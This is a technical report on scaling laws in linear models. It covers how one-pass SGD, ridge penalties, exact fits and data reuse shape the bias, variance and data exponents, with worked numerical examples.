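With eigenvalues of order j^(−a), training learns the first (γN_eff)^(1/a) directions if the student has that many. The unlearned directions together add 1/(2a − 1) times as much to D, which is a third for a = 2 and 71% for a = 1.2. D is therefore of the same order as the number of learned directions. A student with fewer than (γN_eff)^(1/a) coefficients learns along all of them, and D is about M. In both cases

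variance ≈ σ²·min{M, (γN_eff)^(1/a)}/N_eff

For a = 2, γ = 1, σ² = 1 and 10,000 examples, the student has 100 active directions and a variance of 0.01, ignoring the logarithm in N_eff. The variance is the same at a width of 10,000 or a billion, whereas the classical estimate M/N would give 1 at a width of 10,000.

The first example of the variance puzzle had an approximation error of M^(−0.5), a variance of M/N and 10,000 examples, and its risk began to rise near M = 290. With a = 2, the variance stops growing at M = 100, so the risk never starts to rise. The logarithm reduces N_eff to about 750, which gives 27 active directions and a variance of 0.036. This variance is larger, but the risk still does not rise with M.

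A small variance does not imply a good fit. Wu, Zou and colleagues point out that SGD cannot generalise when the inputs have far more dimensions than there are examples, all dimensions have equal variance, and the teacher weights are spread evenly over them. For example, with 10,000 input directions of variance 0.0001 each, a stepsize of 1 and 100 examples, each direction contributes 0.0001 to D, so D is 1. The variance is then only 0.01σ², but the student still misses 98% of the signal.

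### The joint law

Lin and colleagues combine the variance with the other parts of the risk. For 1 < b < a + 1, noise variance of order 1 and γ below a constant, the expected risk is

σ² + Θ(M^(1−b) + (γN_eff)^(−(b−1)/a)) + Θ(min{M, (γN_eff)^(1/a)}/N_eff)

The first Θ holds the approximation error and the bias, and the second holds the variance. The law applies to every M and N.

It becomes simpler if k stands for the number of active directions, min{M, (γN_eff)^(1/a)}. The risk above σ² is then of order

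k^(1−b) + k/N_eff

The first term is the signal that the student misses, and the second is the noise it picks up. The two are equal at k = N_eff^(1/b). Activating more directions brings in more signal than noise until k reaches this value, and more noise than signal after that. Since γ cannot exceed a constant, a single pass activates at most about N_eff^(1/a) directions, so whether the student can get past k = N_eff^(1/b) depends on which of a and b is larger. The logarithm in N_eff matters little for most of what follows, so N replaces N_eff except where the logarithm is mentioned.

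When b is below a, one pass through the data ends before the student reaches the balance point. For a wide student, the ratio of variance to bias is γ^(b/a)·N^(−(1−b/a)), which shrinks as the number of examples N grows. For a = 2, b = 1.5 and γ = 1, the variance is 10% of the bias at 10,000 examples and 1% at 100 million.

For a narrow student with plentiful data, the bias is exponentially small and the variance M/N is the only part of the risk that still depends on N, but it is negligible compared with the approximation error. With M = 100 and a million examples, the variance is 0.0001 and the approximation error is 0.1.

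**b equal to a.** With an isotropic teacher, one pass ends at the balance point if γ is of order 1. The variance of a wide student is

(γN)^(1/a)/N = γ·(γN)^(−(1−1/a))

which is γ times the bias. Both fall with the same exponent in N, and their ratio stays constant however much data the student sees. Lin and colleagues describe the variance in this case as of "strictly higher order" than the other errors, meaning that it becomes negligible as M and N grow. For a constant stepsize and a wide student this is too strong. Their proof shows only that the variance is at most a constant multiple of bias plus approximation error, which is enough for the scaling law.

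For a = b = 2 and γ = 1, the bias and the variance are both 0.01 at 10,000 examples and both 0.0001 at 100 million, so half of the data-dependent loss is variance at every scale. A fitted scaling law still gives the right exponent, because the variance only changes the coefficient c2. Averaging the predictions of many students that share a sketch but train on different samples would remove the variance. The share of the data-dependent loss removed would stay the same as scale grows, whereas it shrinks when b < a.

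The isotropic case is also sensitive to the schedule. In the warmup-stable-decay schedule that Chen and colleagues analyse, the bias depends on the full horizon γN and the variance on the shorter one, so the ratio of variance to bias is γ·(log N)^(1−1/a) instead of γ. For a = 2 and natural logarithms, the ratio is 3γ at 10,000 examples and 4.6γ at a billion. As N grows, the variance slowly overtakes the bias unless γ shrinks.

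**b between a and a + 1.** Most of the signal lies in the strong directions, and one pass at a constant stepsize goes past the balance point. The risk of a wide student falls as N^(−(1−1/a)), whatever b is, because the variance dominates. Lin and colleagues restore the balance by letting the stepsize shrink as

γ ≈ N^(a/b−1)

which limits the student to N^(1/b) active directions. The risk above σ² is then of order M^(1−b) + N^(−(b−1)/b), which again has the Chinchilla form. If M is below N^(1/b), the width already limits the variance, and any stepsize between M^a/N and a constant gives a risk of the same order.

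With the borderline spectrum λ_i = 1/(i·log^a(i+1)) and an isotropic teacher, the variance is smaller than the bias, as in the case b < a, but only by a logarithmic factor. For a = 2, the variance is 0.03 at 10,000 examples and 0.006 at 100 million, compared with the biases of 0.175 and 0.075 found earlier.

### Two cases in numbers

The table gives the value of each term of the law for a = 2, σ² = 1 and 10,000 examples, with all constants set to 1 and logarithms left out.

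| b | γ | M | Approximation | Bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.012 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 2.5 | 0.16 | 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

For b = 1.5, making the student a hundred times wider cuts the approximation error tenfold and leaves the rest of the risk unchanged. The variance is a small part of the risk at both widths. The remaining risk is mostly bias, which only more data or more training on the same data can reduce.

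When b = 2.5 and the stepsize is 1, the variance makes up more than four fifths of the sum, and extra width hardly helps. Reducing the stepsize to 0.16 leaves 40 active directions, raises the bias from 0.001 to 0.004 and lowers the variance from 0.01 to 0.004.

A student of width 40 with a stepsize of 1 would do equally well, because its width limits the active directions to the same number. So a wider model can be worse here. By the formula k^(1−b) + k/N, widening the student from 40 to 100 coefficients at the same stepsize raises its risk from 0.008 to 0.011. Widening it further does no more harm, since the number of active directions stays at 100. A very wide student's risk exceeds that of a student of the best width by a factor of order N^(1/a−1/b), which is N^0.1 for these exponents and so grows slowly with the amount of data.

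With one pass over the data, the variance therefore stops growing with width for every b. Only if b is at most a, or the stepsize is well chosen, is the variance also guaranteed to be small and the risk guaranteed to keep falling up to the width where the variance stops growing.

### What the simulations test

Lin and colleagues simulated the sketched student with σ = 1, γ = 0.1 and eigenvalues scaled to sum to 1. They averaged the risk over 1,000 draws of teacher and sketch, then fitted the three-term law.

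| Spectral exponent | Output of training | Width exponent: fitted (theory) | Data exponent: fitted (theory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5 | last iterate | 0.54 (0.5) | 0.34 (0.33) |
| a = 2 | last iterate | 1.07 (1.0) | 0.49 (0.5) |
| a = 1.5 | average of iterates | 0.59 (0.5) | 0.33 (0.33) |
| a = 2 | average of iterates | 1.09 (1.0) | 0.49 (0.5) |

The runs that returned the average of the iterates used a constant stepsize. For the runs that returned the last iterate, the data exponent is measured against N_eff. It would look lower if measured against the raw number of examples, about 0.30 instead of 0.34 near N = 10,000.

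The agreement is good, but it is weak evidence that the variance vanishes. All the teachers were isotropic, so b equaled a, and in that case the theory gives the variance the same data exponent as the bias. With γ = 0.1, the variance should have been around a tenth of the bias at every sample size. The fitted exponents would have been the same if the variance had been half the bias or a hundredth of it.

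A more informative simulation would fix the stepsize and use an easier target. For a = 2 and b = 2.5, a wide student should show a data exponent of 0.5 if the variance dominates and 0.75 if only the bias matters. Chen and colleagues measured the one-pass variance separately for a = 2 and b = 1.5, but they were studying batch size and kept the width at 64.

### From one pass to language models

Lin and colleagues conjecture that the same mechanism explains the clean scaling laws of large language models. They argue that one-pass SGD regularises the fit, and that language models train for only one pass or a few, so they are underfitted and their variance is too small to appear in the scaling law.

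The part about regularisation has the best support. *The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems* (2021) compares SGD with averaged iterates to ridge regression on a broad class of linear problems. With a tuned constant stepsize and a logarithmic factor more data, SGD does no worse than ridge on any of these problems, whatever the ridge penalty. On some, even the best-tuned ridge regression needs quadratically more data to match SGD.

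*Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares the formulas for SGD and ridge regression. In both, the variance has the form σ²·D/N, where D counts each direction above a threshold fully and each direction below it by the square of its size relative to the threshold. The threshold is 1/(γN_eff) for SGD, and for ridge it is the penalty per example plus a contribution from the weak directions. In the running example, with a stepsize of 1 and an N_eff of 750, one pass of SGD limits the variance about as much as a ridge fit with a threshold of 0.0013 would. Explicit regularisation could therefore hide the variance as well as one-pass SGD does.

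The strength of this implicit penalty depends on the stepsize and the length of the run, though, and a single pass may make it too strong or too weak. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues collect results showing that one-pass SGD attains the best possible worst-case rate only when b is at least a. When b is below a, the variance disappears most completely, but one pass is too short, so the hidden variance is a sign of underfitting. The scaling law doesn't require stopping after one pass in this case, since Lin and colleagues showed in their 2025 work on data reuse that the variance can stay hidden after several passes.

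It is much less certain that language models are underfitted in this sense. A short training run is not enough to establish it, because underfitting in the linear theory means having fewer than about N^(1/b) active directions, and one pass at a large stepsize exceeds that number when b is above a. The transformers of Bordelon and Mori, whose best starting stepsize shrank with longer training, are consistent with b above a for text. If b is above a, engineers hide the variance by choosing a learning rate small enough to balance noise against bias, not by limiting the number of passes. The law would keep its form, but a team that scaled up its data without retuning the learning rate could see a different exponent.

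Lin and colleagues also cite Muennighoff and colleagues, who trained language models for up to seven passes over their training data and found that the simple law no longer fitted. This could mean that repetition had made the variance visible. A simpler explanation is also plausible, that a model learns less from a repeated text than from a new one, and it requires no increase in variance. The experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

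One could measure the variance directly by training several networks from the same initialisation on different samples and comparing the loss of each with the loss of their average prediction. Neal and colleagues made a related measurement in deep networks, separating the variance due to the training sample from the variance due to initialisation and optimisation.

The later paper *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* writes the result of Lin and colleagues as a term in model size, a term in data and a constant, with no variance term. Leaving out the variance is safe when b is at most a, or when the stepsize is tuned for each sample size, but it gives the wrong data exponent for an easier target (b greater than a) at a fixed stepsize.

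### Limits of the theorem

The upper bound on the risk requires the fourth moment of the inputs along any direction to be at most a constant α times the square of the variance, which is a weaker condition than Gaussian inputs. For Gaussian inputs, α is 3. Without a sketch, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues state matching bounds with the same D for a wider class of inputs, whose rescaled components are independent and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. With a sketch, the lower bound relies on the inputs being Gaussian, which makes the signal a narrow student misses independent of the student's features.

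Text data could violate even the weaker condition. A feature that equals 1 when a certain rare word appears and 0 otherwise has α of at least 1/p, where p is the word's frequency, so α is at least a million for a word that occurs once in a million tokens. The upper bound multiplies the label signal by α, and the largest stepsize it allows is proportional to 1/α, so the bound would be almost useless for a student with such features. The variance might still be small, but the theorem does not prove that it is.

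All the bounds hold only up to constant factors that depend on a and b, so they don't rule out a small rise in risk with width. Suppose a = b = 1.5 and γ = 1, with 10,000 examples and all constants equal to 1. The sum of approximation error and variance rises from 0.088 at M = 290 to 0.093 at M = 460, where the variance stops growing, and then falls again. Different constants would remove or enlarge this bump. With γ = 0.1, the variance stops growing at M = 100, so the bump does not occur.

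*Noise level.* The scaling law assumes that σ² is of order 1, and the variance is proportional to σ². With a = 2, b = 1.5 and γ = 1, a wide student has a variance of σ²·N^(−1/2) and a bias of N^(−1/4), so the bias is larger only when N exceeds (σ²)⁴. That threshold is 10,000 examples if σ² is 10 and 100 million if it is 100. For very noisy labels, it can be more examples than an experiment uses.

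The exponents describe an average over random teacher weights. The variance formula and the bounds of Wu, Bartlett and colleagues also hold for a fixed teacher, but the comparison with the bias does not hold for every teacher. If the label depends only on the first direction, one pass removes essentially all the bias of a wide student. For a = 2 and 10,000 examples, the variance of 0.01 is then nearly the whole risk above σ².

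For very easy targets, where b ≥ a + 1, the upper and lower bounds on the bias do not match. At a constant stepsize this gap hardly matters for a wide student, because the variance is about (γN_eff)^(1/a)/N_eff, which exceeds both bounds once N is large.

The gap between the bounds on the bias matters after tuning. For a = 2, b = 4 and 10,000 examples, the stepsize N^(a/b−1) is 0.01, which leaves 10 active directions and a variance of 0.001. The bounds place the bias between 0.001 and 0.01. An infinitely wide student has a bias near 0.001, since its bias law holds for every b, but the theorem does not determine the rate for a sketched student of moderate width.

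## What happens when the model is trained to convergence?

One pass of SGD stops long before the student fits its training sample. If training instead repeats gradient steps on the same N examples until the training loss stops falling, the result is a least-squares fit that no longer depends on the stepsize or the number of steps. When the student has more coefficients than examples, many choices of coefficients give zero training error. Gradient descent started from zero ends at the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, called the minimum-norm fit.

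Ridge regression adds a penalty on squared coefficients to this problem. From here on, λ without a subscript is the penalty per example (the earlier p/N), and λ_i is still the i-th eigenvalue. As λ shrinks to zero, the ridge solution approaches the least-squares or minimum-norm fit, so the theory of ridge regression also covers these fits.

### The threshold κ

With finite data and width, a ridge student keeps on average a share λ_i/(λ_i + κ) of the teacher's weight along direction i, instead of the λ_i/(λ_i + λ) it would keep with unlimited data and width. The threshold κ is larger than λ and solves

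λ = κ·(1 − d(κ)/N)·(1 − d(κ)/M)

d(κ) = sum over i of λ_i/(λ_i + κ)

Directions with eigenvalues well above κ each add nearly 1 to d(κ) and those well below it each add nearly 0, so d(κ) is roughly the number of directions the student learns. For a = 2 and κ = 0.0001, the student keeps half of the weight along direction 100, and d(κ) is about 157.

The factor 1 − d/N accounts for the finite sample. For an infinitely wide student with weights w, the ridge solution satisfies

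λ·w = average over the sample of (training error)·x

where the error is the label minus the prediction. Each example pulls the fit toward its own label, so the student's error on that example is smaller than it would be if training had left the example out. On average, the ratio of the two errors is 1 − d/N. If we replace the training errors with the larger left-out errors, the equation becomes

κ·w = average of (left-out error)·x, with κ = λ/(1 − d/N)

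A left-out error comes from a fit that did not use the example, so the average behaves as it would with unlimited data. The solution is then ordinary ridge regression with penalty κ.

Atanasov and colleagues show that the average squared training error is (1 − d/N)² times the test risk, for students of any width. Since d can be estimated from the training inputs alone, this relation gives an estimate of the test risk without test data. The method is called generalised cross-validation.

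The factor 1 − d/M arises in the same way, because the M random features are a sample from all possible features, just as the N examples are a sample from all possible inputs. With unlimited data and no penalty, the equation gives d(κ) = M, the condition that set the threshold for the approximation error.

If λ is zero and the student cannot learn every direction, one of the two factors must be zero. As κ falls from a large value, d(κ) rises and reaches the smaller of M and N first, so d(κ) = min(M, N). For a power-law spectrum this gives

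κ ≈ K·min(M, N)^(−a)

with the same constant K as before, 2.47 for a = 2. A penalty much larger than this value sets the threshold itself, so that κ ≈ λ, and a much smaller one has almost no effect unless M is close to N.

With a = 2 and 10,000 examples, a very wide student trained without a penalty has κ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ and learns at least half of the teacher's weight along each of the first 6,400 directions. One pass of SGD over the same data with γ = 1 learns about 100 directions.

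### Noise that more data cannot remove

Learning so many directions also lets in far more noise. Let E be the risk of a very wide student above σ². Its error on a new example has variance σ² + E, and the same random errors disturb the fit, so

E = B + (σ² + E)·d₂/N

B is the sum of i^(−b)·(κ/(λ_i + κ))², the squared part of the signal that the average fit misses. The number d₂ is the sum of the squared shares (λ_i/(λ_i + κ))². Solving for E gives

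E = (B + σ²·d₂/N)/(1 − d₂/N)

For a power-law spectrum, d₂ is (1 − 1/a) times d. Without a penalty d equals N, so d₂/N is 1 − 1/a for every sample size, and

E ≈ a·B + (a − 1)·σ²

The first term falls as N grows, but the second does not depend on N. The total risk therefore levels off at 2σ² for a = 2 and at 1.2σ² for a = 1.2. Noise adds less to the risk when the spectrum is flatter, because the student fits much of the noise using many weak directions, which barely affect its predictions on new inputs.

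Maloney and colleagues derived the same noise term with a different method and confirmed it in simulations. Defilippis and colleagues also found that the risk can stop falling as the sample size grows when a fit has at least as many features as examples and a very small penalty.

Theorists call this outcome tempered overfitting, meaning that the student fits all the noise and this adds a fixed amount of error. Overfitting is benign if the added error shrinks to zero as the sample grows, and catastrophic if it grows without limit. The formula for E gives all three outcomes for spectra that appeared earlier. For the borderline eigenvalues 1/(i·log^a(i+1)), d₂/N is of order 1/log N, so the noise error slowly vanishes and overfitting is benign. For λ_i = exp(−i), d₂ is about N − 1, so the noise error is about (N − 1)·σ² and overfitting is catastrophic. Power-law spectra fall between these two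 cases and give tempered overfitting.

The plateau also ends if the data have only a finite number L of directions. Once both N and M exceed L, the noise error is σ²·L/(N − L), which falls as 1/N for large N. Maloney and colleagues simulated this with L = 1,000, a = 3.33 and a noise variance of 10^(−8). With a tuned penalty, the loss fell as N^(−2.33) up to about 1,000 examples and as 1/N after that. They suggest that a change to 1/N decay at an otherwise unexplained scale could indicate that a model has exhausted the directions in its data.

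### The peak where width equals sample size

For a student of finite width, the risk depends on which of M and N is smaller. Write A(M) for the approximation error at width M. Without a penalty, the risk above σ² is

- for M < N: A(M)/(1 − M/N) + σ²·M/(N − M)
- for M > N: a·B + A(N)·N/(M − N) + σ²·[(a − 1) + N/(M − N)]

Both expressions grow without bound as M approaches N. When M = N, the student has just enough coefficients to fit every example exactly, and only one set of them does so. To fit the noise, that solution needs very large coefficients along the weakest directions of the sample. A wider student has many exact fits, and the minimum-norm fit avoids such large coefficients.

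The table shows the risk above σ² for a = 2, b = 1.5, σ² = 1 and 1,000 examples. The last column uses the penalty that minimizes the risk at each width, calculated from the general formula of Atanasov and colleagues.

| M | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 1.25 | 0.29 |
| 900 | 9.9 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | infinite | 0.28 |
| 1,100 | 12 | 0.28 |
| 2,000 | 2.2 | 0.27 |
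| 10,000 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| unlimited | 1.13 | 0.27 |

A student that always predicts zero has a risk 2.61 above σ², so near the peak the trained student does several times worse than an untrained one. Without a penalty, the best width is about 100. Widening the student beyond the peak reduces the risk again, a pattern known as double descent, but here even an infinitely wide student does worse than one of width 100.

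The risk still becomes infinite at M = 1,000 when the labels are noiseless, because the signal that the student cannot represent disturbs the fit as label noise would. Without label noise, the second descent ends lower than the first, at 0.13 for unlimited width compared with 0.23 for the best width below the peak. Whether very wide models without regularisation beat well-chosen narrow ones therefore depends on how noisy the labels are.

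### How a penalty removes the peak

At M = N the equation for κ becomes λ = κ·(1 − d/N)², so

1 − d/N = √(λ/κ)

Any positive penalty λ keeps d below N and the risk finite. Close to the peak, the noise error is about σ²/(2√(λ/κ)). A penalty of 1% of κ limits it to about 5σ², and a penalty 100 times smaller makes it about ten times larger. Defilippis and colleagues state more generally that the risk at M = N grows as λ^(−1/2) as λ shrinks to zero.

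The best penalty is much larger than that. For a very wide student with noisy labels, the missed signal is of order κ^((b−1)/a) and the noise error is of order σ²·κ^(−1/a)/N. The two are equal when κ is about N^(−a/b), which leaves about N^(1/b) learned directions. A tuned stepsize achieves the same balance in one-pass SGD. In the table, the best penalty for a very wide student gives a d of about 140 out of a possible 1,000. The squared training error is then 0.94, slightly below the noise variance, and the total test risk is 1.27.

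With this penalty, the risk in the table falls steadily with width and barely changes after M = 500. We therefore cannot tell from a risk curve without a turning point whether a penalty or a single pass kept the variance down.

If the penalty λ stays fixed while the data grow, the missed signal stops shrinking once N is much larger than λ^(−1/a), because the threshold stays at λ. With a = 2, b = 1.5 and λ = 0.0001, a very wide student's risk stays at least 0.17 above σ², so λ has to shrink as the sample grows.

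### A joint law for noiseless, isotropic teachers

The formula that Maloney and colleagues fitted to students with the best ridge penalty becomes simpler when M and N are far below the number of directions in the data. For noiseless labels and an isotropic teacher with weights of variance 1, the loss is then close to

L0·(1/M + 1/N)^(a−1)

In this report's notation, L0 equals K. The formula resembles the one that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to language models, with equal exponents for width and data.

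Maloney and colleagues solved the model without a penalty, obtaining K·N^(1−a)/(1 − N/M) for M > N and the same expression with M and N exchanged for M < N. Their simulations with a = 2 and 6,000 latent directions matched this solution closely, including the peak. When they tuned the penalty numerically, the peak disappeared and the joint formula fitted the results, but they did not derive that formula.

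The general formula of Atanasov and colleagues shows how good the fit should be. With a power-law spectrum and an isotropic teacher, a student that learns d directions has an error of

(K/a)·d^(1−a) / [1 − (1 − 1/a)·d·(1/M + 1/N) + (1 − 2/a)·d²/(M·N)]

For a = 2 the last term disappears. The error is then lowest at d = MN/(M + N), where it equals K·(1/M + 1/N), so the joint formula is exact. For other values of a, the formula is an approximation. At M = N, the lowest possible error is about 9% above the formula's value for a = 1.5 and about 28% below it for a = 3. The formula still gives the right exponents in every case, because it has the right limits when one of M and N is much larger than the other.

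For a = 2 and M = N = 1,000, the best penalty reduces the number of learned directions from 1,000 to 500 and gives an error of 0.0049. For a student ten times wider, the best penalty lowers the error by only 1%. Maloney and colleagues conclude from such results that double descent is an artefact of omitting regularisation in a small region around M = N. This is true for noiseless labels, but in the table above, where σ² = 1, a student without a penalty has at least four times the error of a tuned one at every width from 500 upward.

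They also conclude that parameters and data should grow together, because each new example gives information about one more direction and the student needs one more coefficient to represent it. Starting from M = N = 1,000 with a = 2, increasing the data tenfold reduces the error from 0.0049 to 0.0027, while increasing both data and width tenfold reduces it to 0.00049. They cite a collection of influential machine-learning systems from 1952 to 2021, in which parameter counts grew almost exactly in proportion to training-set sizes. That pattern reflects what practitioners did and doesn't establish that it was the best choice.

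This conclusion depends on noiseless labels. Defilippis and colleagues calculated the smallest width that achieves the best possible rate when labels are noisy. For b up to a + 1, this width is of order N^(1/b), the number of directions worth learning. With b = 1.5 and 10,000 examples, it is about 460 features instead of 10,000.

Easier targets require more features than there are directions worth learning, because the random sketch adds its own error. For b between a + 1 and 2a + 1, the smallest width is of order N^((b−a)/b). With a = 2, b = 4 and 10,000 examples, only about 10 directions are worth learning, but the student needs about 100 features. Rudi and Rosasco's earlier upper bound, from 2017, gives about 320.

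### Why published data exponents differ

Different papers report different exponents for the same spectrum and target because they study different training procedures and noise levels. In each case, the error of a very wide student is of order k^(1−b), where k is the number of directions it learns from N examples.

| Training | Labels | Directions learned | Data exponent | a = 2, b = 1.5 | a = b = 2 |
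|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass of SGD, b at most a | noisy | N^(1/a) | (b − 1)/a | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Ridge with the best penalty, b at most 2a + 1 | noisy | N^(1/b) | (b − 1)/b | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Exact fit without a penalty | noiseless | N | min(b − 1, 2a) | 0.5 | 1 |

With a = 2, b = 1.5 and 10,000 examples, one pass learns about 100 directions, the best regularisation about 460 and the exact fit about 10,000. With constants set to 1, their errors are 0.1, 0.046 and 0.01. Lin and colleagues derived the first row, and Caponnetto and De Vito the second. The exponents that Spigler and colleagues predicted for kernel regression on images belong in the last row, as do those of Bahri and colleagues.

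The differences are smaller for flat spectra. For a = b = 1.2, the exponents are 0.17, 0.17 and 0.2. An experiment on such data would need precise measurements to tell an exact fit from a regularised one by its slope.

The earlier match between one-pass SGD and a ridge threshold also appears in the exponents. Suppose λ shrinks as N^(−l). For l below a and b at most 2a + 1, the risk above σ² is of order

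N^(−l(b−1)/a) + σ²·N^(−(1−l/a))

Setting l = 1 corresponds to adding a fixed penalty to the total squared error, with no division by N. The exponents are then (b − 1)/a and 1 − 1/a, the same as those of the bias and the variance in one-pass SGD at a constant stepsize. Defilippis and colleagues point out this match and identify the penalty with the inverse of the learning rate. The bias and the variance fall equally fast at l = a/b, which gives the middle row of the table.

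For l above a, the penalty is too small to matter. The error first falls with the noiseless exponent, then levels off when it reaches the noise plateau. Cui and colleagues described this crossover between noiseless and noisy behaviour for kernel regression in 2021. They identified four regimes, which Atanasov and colleagues recover from the equation for κ. Depending on the penalty and the noise level, the risk is limited by the unlearned signal, the penalty, noise at a constant level, or noise that the penalty gradually reduces.

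A single training procedure can therefore produce two exponents. With a = 2, b = 1.5 and σ² = 0.01, a very wide student without a penalty has a signal error of about 4.2·N^(−1/2). Its error reaches the noise plateau at about 170,000 examples, so the measured slope would be close to 0.5 at 10,000 examples and close to zero at ten million. With a penalty tuned at each sample size, the slope instead changes from 0.5 to 0.33.

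### Two kinds of exponent, and a duality

Bahri and colleagues sort scaling behaviour into four regimes by asking which quantity is scarce and which one grows:

| | Growing the scarce quantity | Growing the plentiful quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Width is scarce (M far below N) | loss falls as a power of M that depends on the data | loss approaches its plateau as 1/N |
| Data are scarce (N far below M) | loss falls as a power of N that depends on the data | loss approaches its plateau as 1/M |

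They call the behaviour in the first column resolution-limited, because a larger model or sample resolves finer detail in the target. They call the behaviour in the second column variance-limited, because the remaining gap comes from random fluctuations, whose variance is inversely proportional to the sample size or width.

The formulas without a penalty contain both kinds of exponent. For M below N, the noiseless error is A(M)/(1 − M/N), which is approximately A(M) + A(M)·M/N. The first term falls as M^(1−b) for targets with b below a + 1, and the second falls as 1/N. For a student of width 100 trained on 10,000 examples, the second term is 1% of the first, and doubling the data reduces it to 0.5%.

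The exponent of 1 does not depend on the spectrum or the target. Bahri and colleagues argue that it appears whenever a trained model has a smooth limit as one quantity grows, because the first correction to that limit is proportional to the inverse of the quantity. They tested this on fully connected and convolutional networks, with squared error and cross-entropy. For networks of about 1,000 parameters, the loss approached its limit as 1/N. For wide networks trained on about 100 examples, it approached the infinite-width loss as 1/width. In a deep network the parameter count grows as the square of the width, so the width exponent of 1 becomes 1/2 when measured in parameters.

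Atanasov and colleagues object to calling these four separate regimes. In any given model, one quantity is the bottleneck and its exponent depends on the data, while the other's exponent is 1. They reserve "regime" for what decides the bottleneck's exponent, such as label noise or the penalty. A measured exponent near 1 can mean that the experimenter increased the plentiful quantity and subtracted the plateau, in which case it can't be used to infer a or b.

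They also found exceptions to the exponent of 1. If the student's features have unequal strengths, with variances falling as j^(−s), the finite-width correction shrinks as M^(−(1−s)/s) for s between 1/2 and 1. For s = 0.75 the exponent is 1/3. For s above 1, the correction does not vanish even at infinite width, because a few strong features dominate the fit.

Bahri and colleagues use "duality" to mean that swapping features and training examples turns one of their loss formulas into the other. With unlimited data, the student's predictions lie in the span of M random features, and the error is the part of the target outside that span. With unlimited width and noiseless labels, the minimum-norm weights lie in the span of the N training inputs, and the error comes from the part of the teacher's weights outside that span. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the data and width exponents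 were both close to a − 1.

The duality is exact only for isotropic teachers and noiseless labels. Label noise breaks it because a narrow student with unlimited data averages the noise away, while the noise adds (a − 1)·σ² to the error of a wide student with limited data. For anisotropic teachers with noiseless labels and b below a + 1, the exponents still agree but the constants differ. The error of an infinitely wide student with N examples is a + 1 − b times the error of a student of width N with unlimited data. With a = 2, this ratio is 1.5 for b = 1.5 and 0.5 for b = 2.5.

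For targets with b above a + 1, the exponents differ too, because the width exponent is capped at a lower value. Finite width limits learning long before the sample size reaches M. The sketch adds an error of order N^(1−a)/M, which, for b up to 2a + 1, exceeds the unlearned signal of order N^(1−b) once N is above M^(1/(b−a)). With a = 2, b = 4 and M = 10,000, this happens at about 100 examples, when the student still has a hundred times more coefficients than examples. The error then falls as 1/N instead of N^(−3).

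### A rigorous version

The derivations in Atanasov et al. and Maloney et al. assume that width, sample size and the number of directions all grow to infinity in proportion, and that the features behave like Gaussian variables. Defilippis et al. proved a version for finite M and N that allows infinitely many directions and nonlinear features.

Their result is a deterministic equivalent, which is a formula without randomness that closely matches a random quantity. The test risk depends on the training inputs and the random features that the experimenter happened to draw. The formula depends only on M, N, the penalty, the noise variance, the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients, through the same equation for κ. With high probability over the draw, the relative difference between the risk and the formula is at most of order

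N^(−1/2) + M^(−1/2)

up to logarithms, for spectra that decay regularly and penalties that are not too small. The bound is on the relative difference, which is essential for scaling laws. If the risk falls as 1/N, an absolute error of N^(−1/2) would soon be larger than the risk itself.

In simulations with a few hundred examples, the formula closely matched the measured risk across widths and penalties, including at the peak. One test used random nonlinear features of 300 clothing images from FashionMNIST.

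The theorem has two main restrictions. First, the features must satisfy a strong condition that keeps random sums of them close to their averages, which many nonlinear features violate. Defilippis and colleagues expect the result to hold more widely, and the images are some evidence for that, since they aren't guaranteed to meet the condition. Second, the penalty must be positive. For students at least as wide as the sample, the proof of the exponents covers penalties down to N^(−(a+1/12)) per example. This range includes the best penalty, N^(−a/b), and reaches slightly below N^(−a), where the noise plateau begins, but it excludes an exact fit with no penalty.

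## What changes when training examples are reused or batched?

When b is below a, a single pass stops too early, while training to convergence adds noise that more data cannot remove. In practice, people often stop between these extremes, after several passes over the sample. Lin and colleagues (2025) study data reuse by running SGD on the sketched student for L steps, drawing one of the same N examples at random at each step. After N steps, SGD has used only about 63% of the sample, because it has drawn some examples more than once.

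### The fluctuation term

Reuse brings in a new source of randomness. Two runs on the same sample end with different coefficients because they draw the examples in different orders. Full-batch gradient descent, which averages the gradient over all N examples at every step, has no such randomness. Let θ be its coefficients after L steps and v the coefficients of SGD with the same stepsizes. For a given sample, v averages to θ over the random draws. The risk of v is

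R_M(v) = min R + (min R_M − min R) + (R_M(θ) − min R_M) + (R_M(v) − R_M(θ))

The first two terms are the irreducible risk and the approximation error, as before. The third is the excess risk of gradient descent, which again splits into bias and variance. The last is the fluctuation, the fifth part of the risk. Its average cannot be negative, because the risk is quadratic and v scatters around θ. Gradient descent therefore has a lower expected risk than SGD with the same stepsizes, but each of its steps takes N times as much computation.

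To estimate the fluctuation, let k = (γL)^(1/a) be the number of active directions of a wide student, and set σ² = 1. As with one pass, noise from L random draws adds about 1/L to the risk per active direction, so the fluctuation is about k/L. The variance comes from randomness in the sample itself. Every pass reuses the same sample, so extra steps do not average this randomness out, and the variance is about k/N. Once L exceeds N, the fluctuation is smaller than the variance.

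Lin and colleagues prove that the fluctuation is at most of order log N·(k/L + γk/N), with L replaced by L/log₂L for their halving schedule. Their stepsize is at most of order 1/log N, which keeps the γk/N term, including its log N factor, no larger than the variance. They have a matching lower bound only for runs of up to about N/γ steps.

### How many passes pay off

For b < a + 1 and γL up to N^a, the risk of gradient descent above σ² is of order

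M^(1−b) + (γL)^(−(b−1)/a) + min{M, (γL)^(1/a)}/N

The bias depends on the number of steps L, and only the variance depends on the number of distinct examples N. If b ≤ a and γL ≤ N^(a/b), the variance and the fluctuation are at most of the same order as the other terms. The risk of SGD above σ² is then of order M^(1−b) + (γL)^(−(b−1)/a), which is the one-pass law with L in place of N. At L = N^(a/b), the data exponent rises from (b−1)/a to (b−1)/b, the same as for ridge regression with the best penalty.

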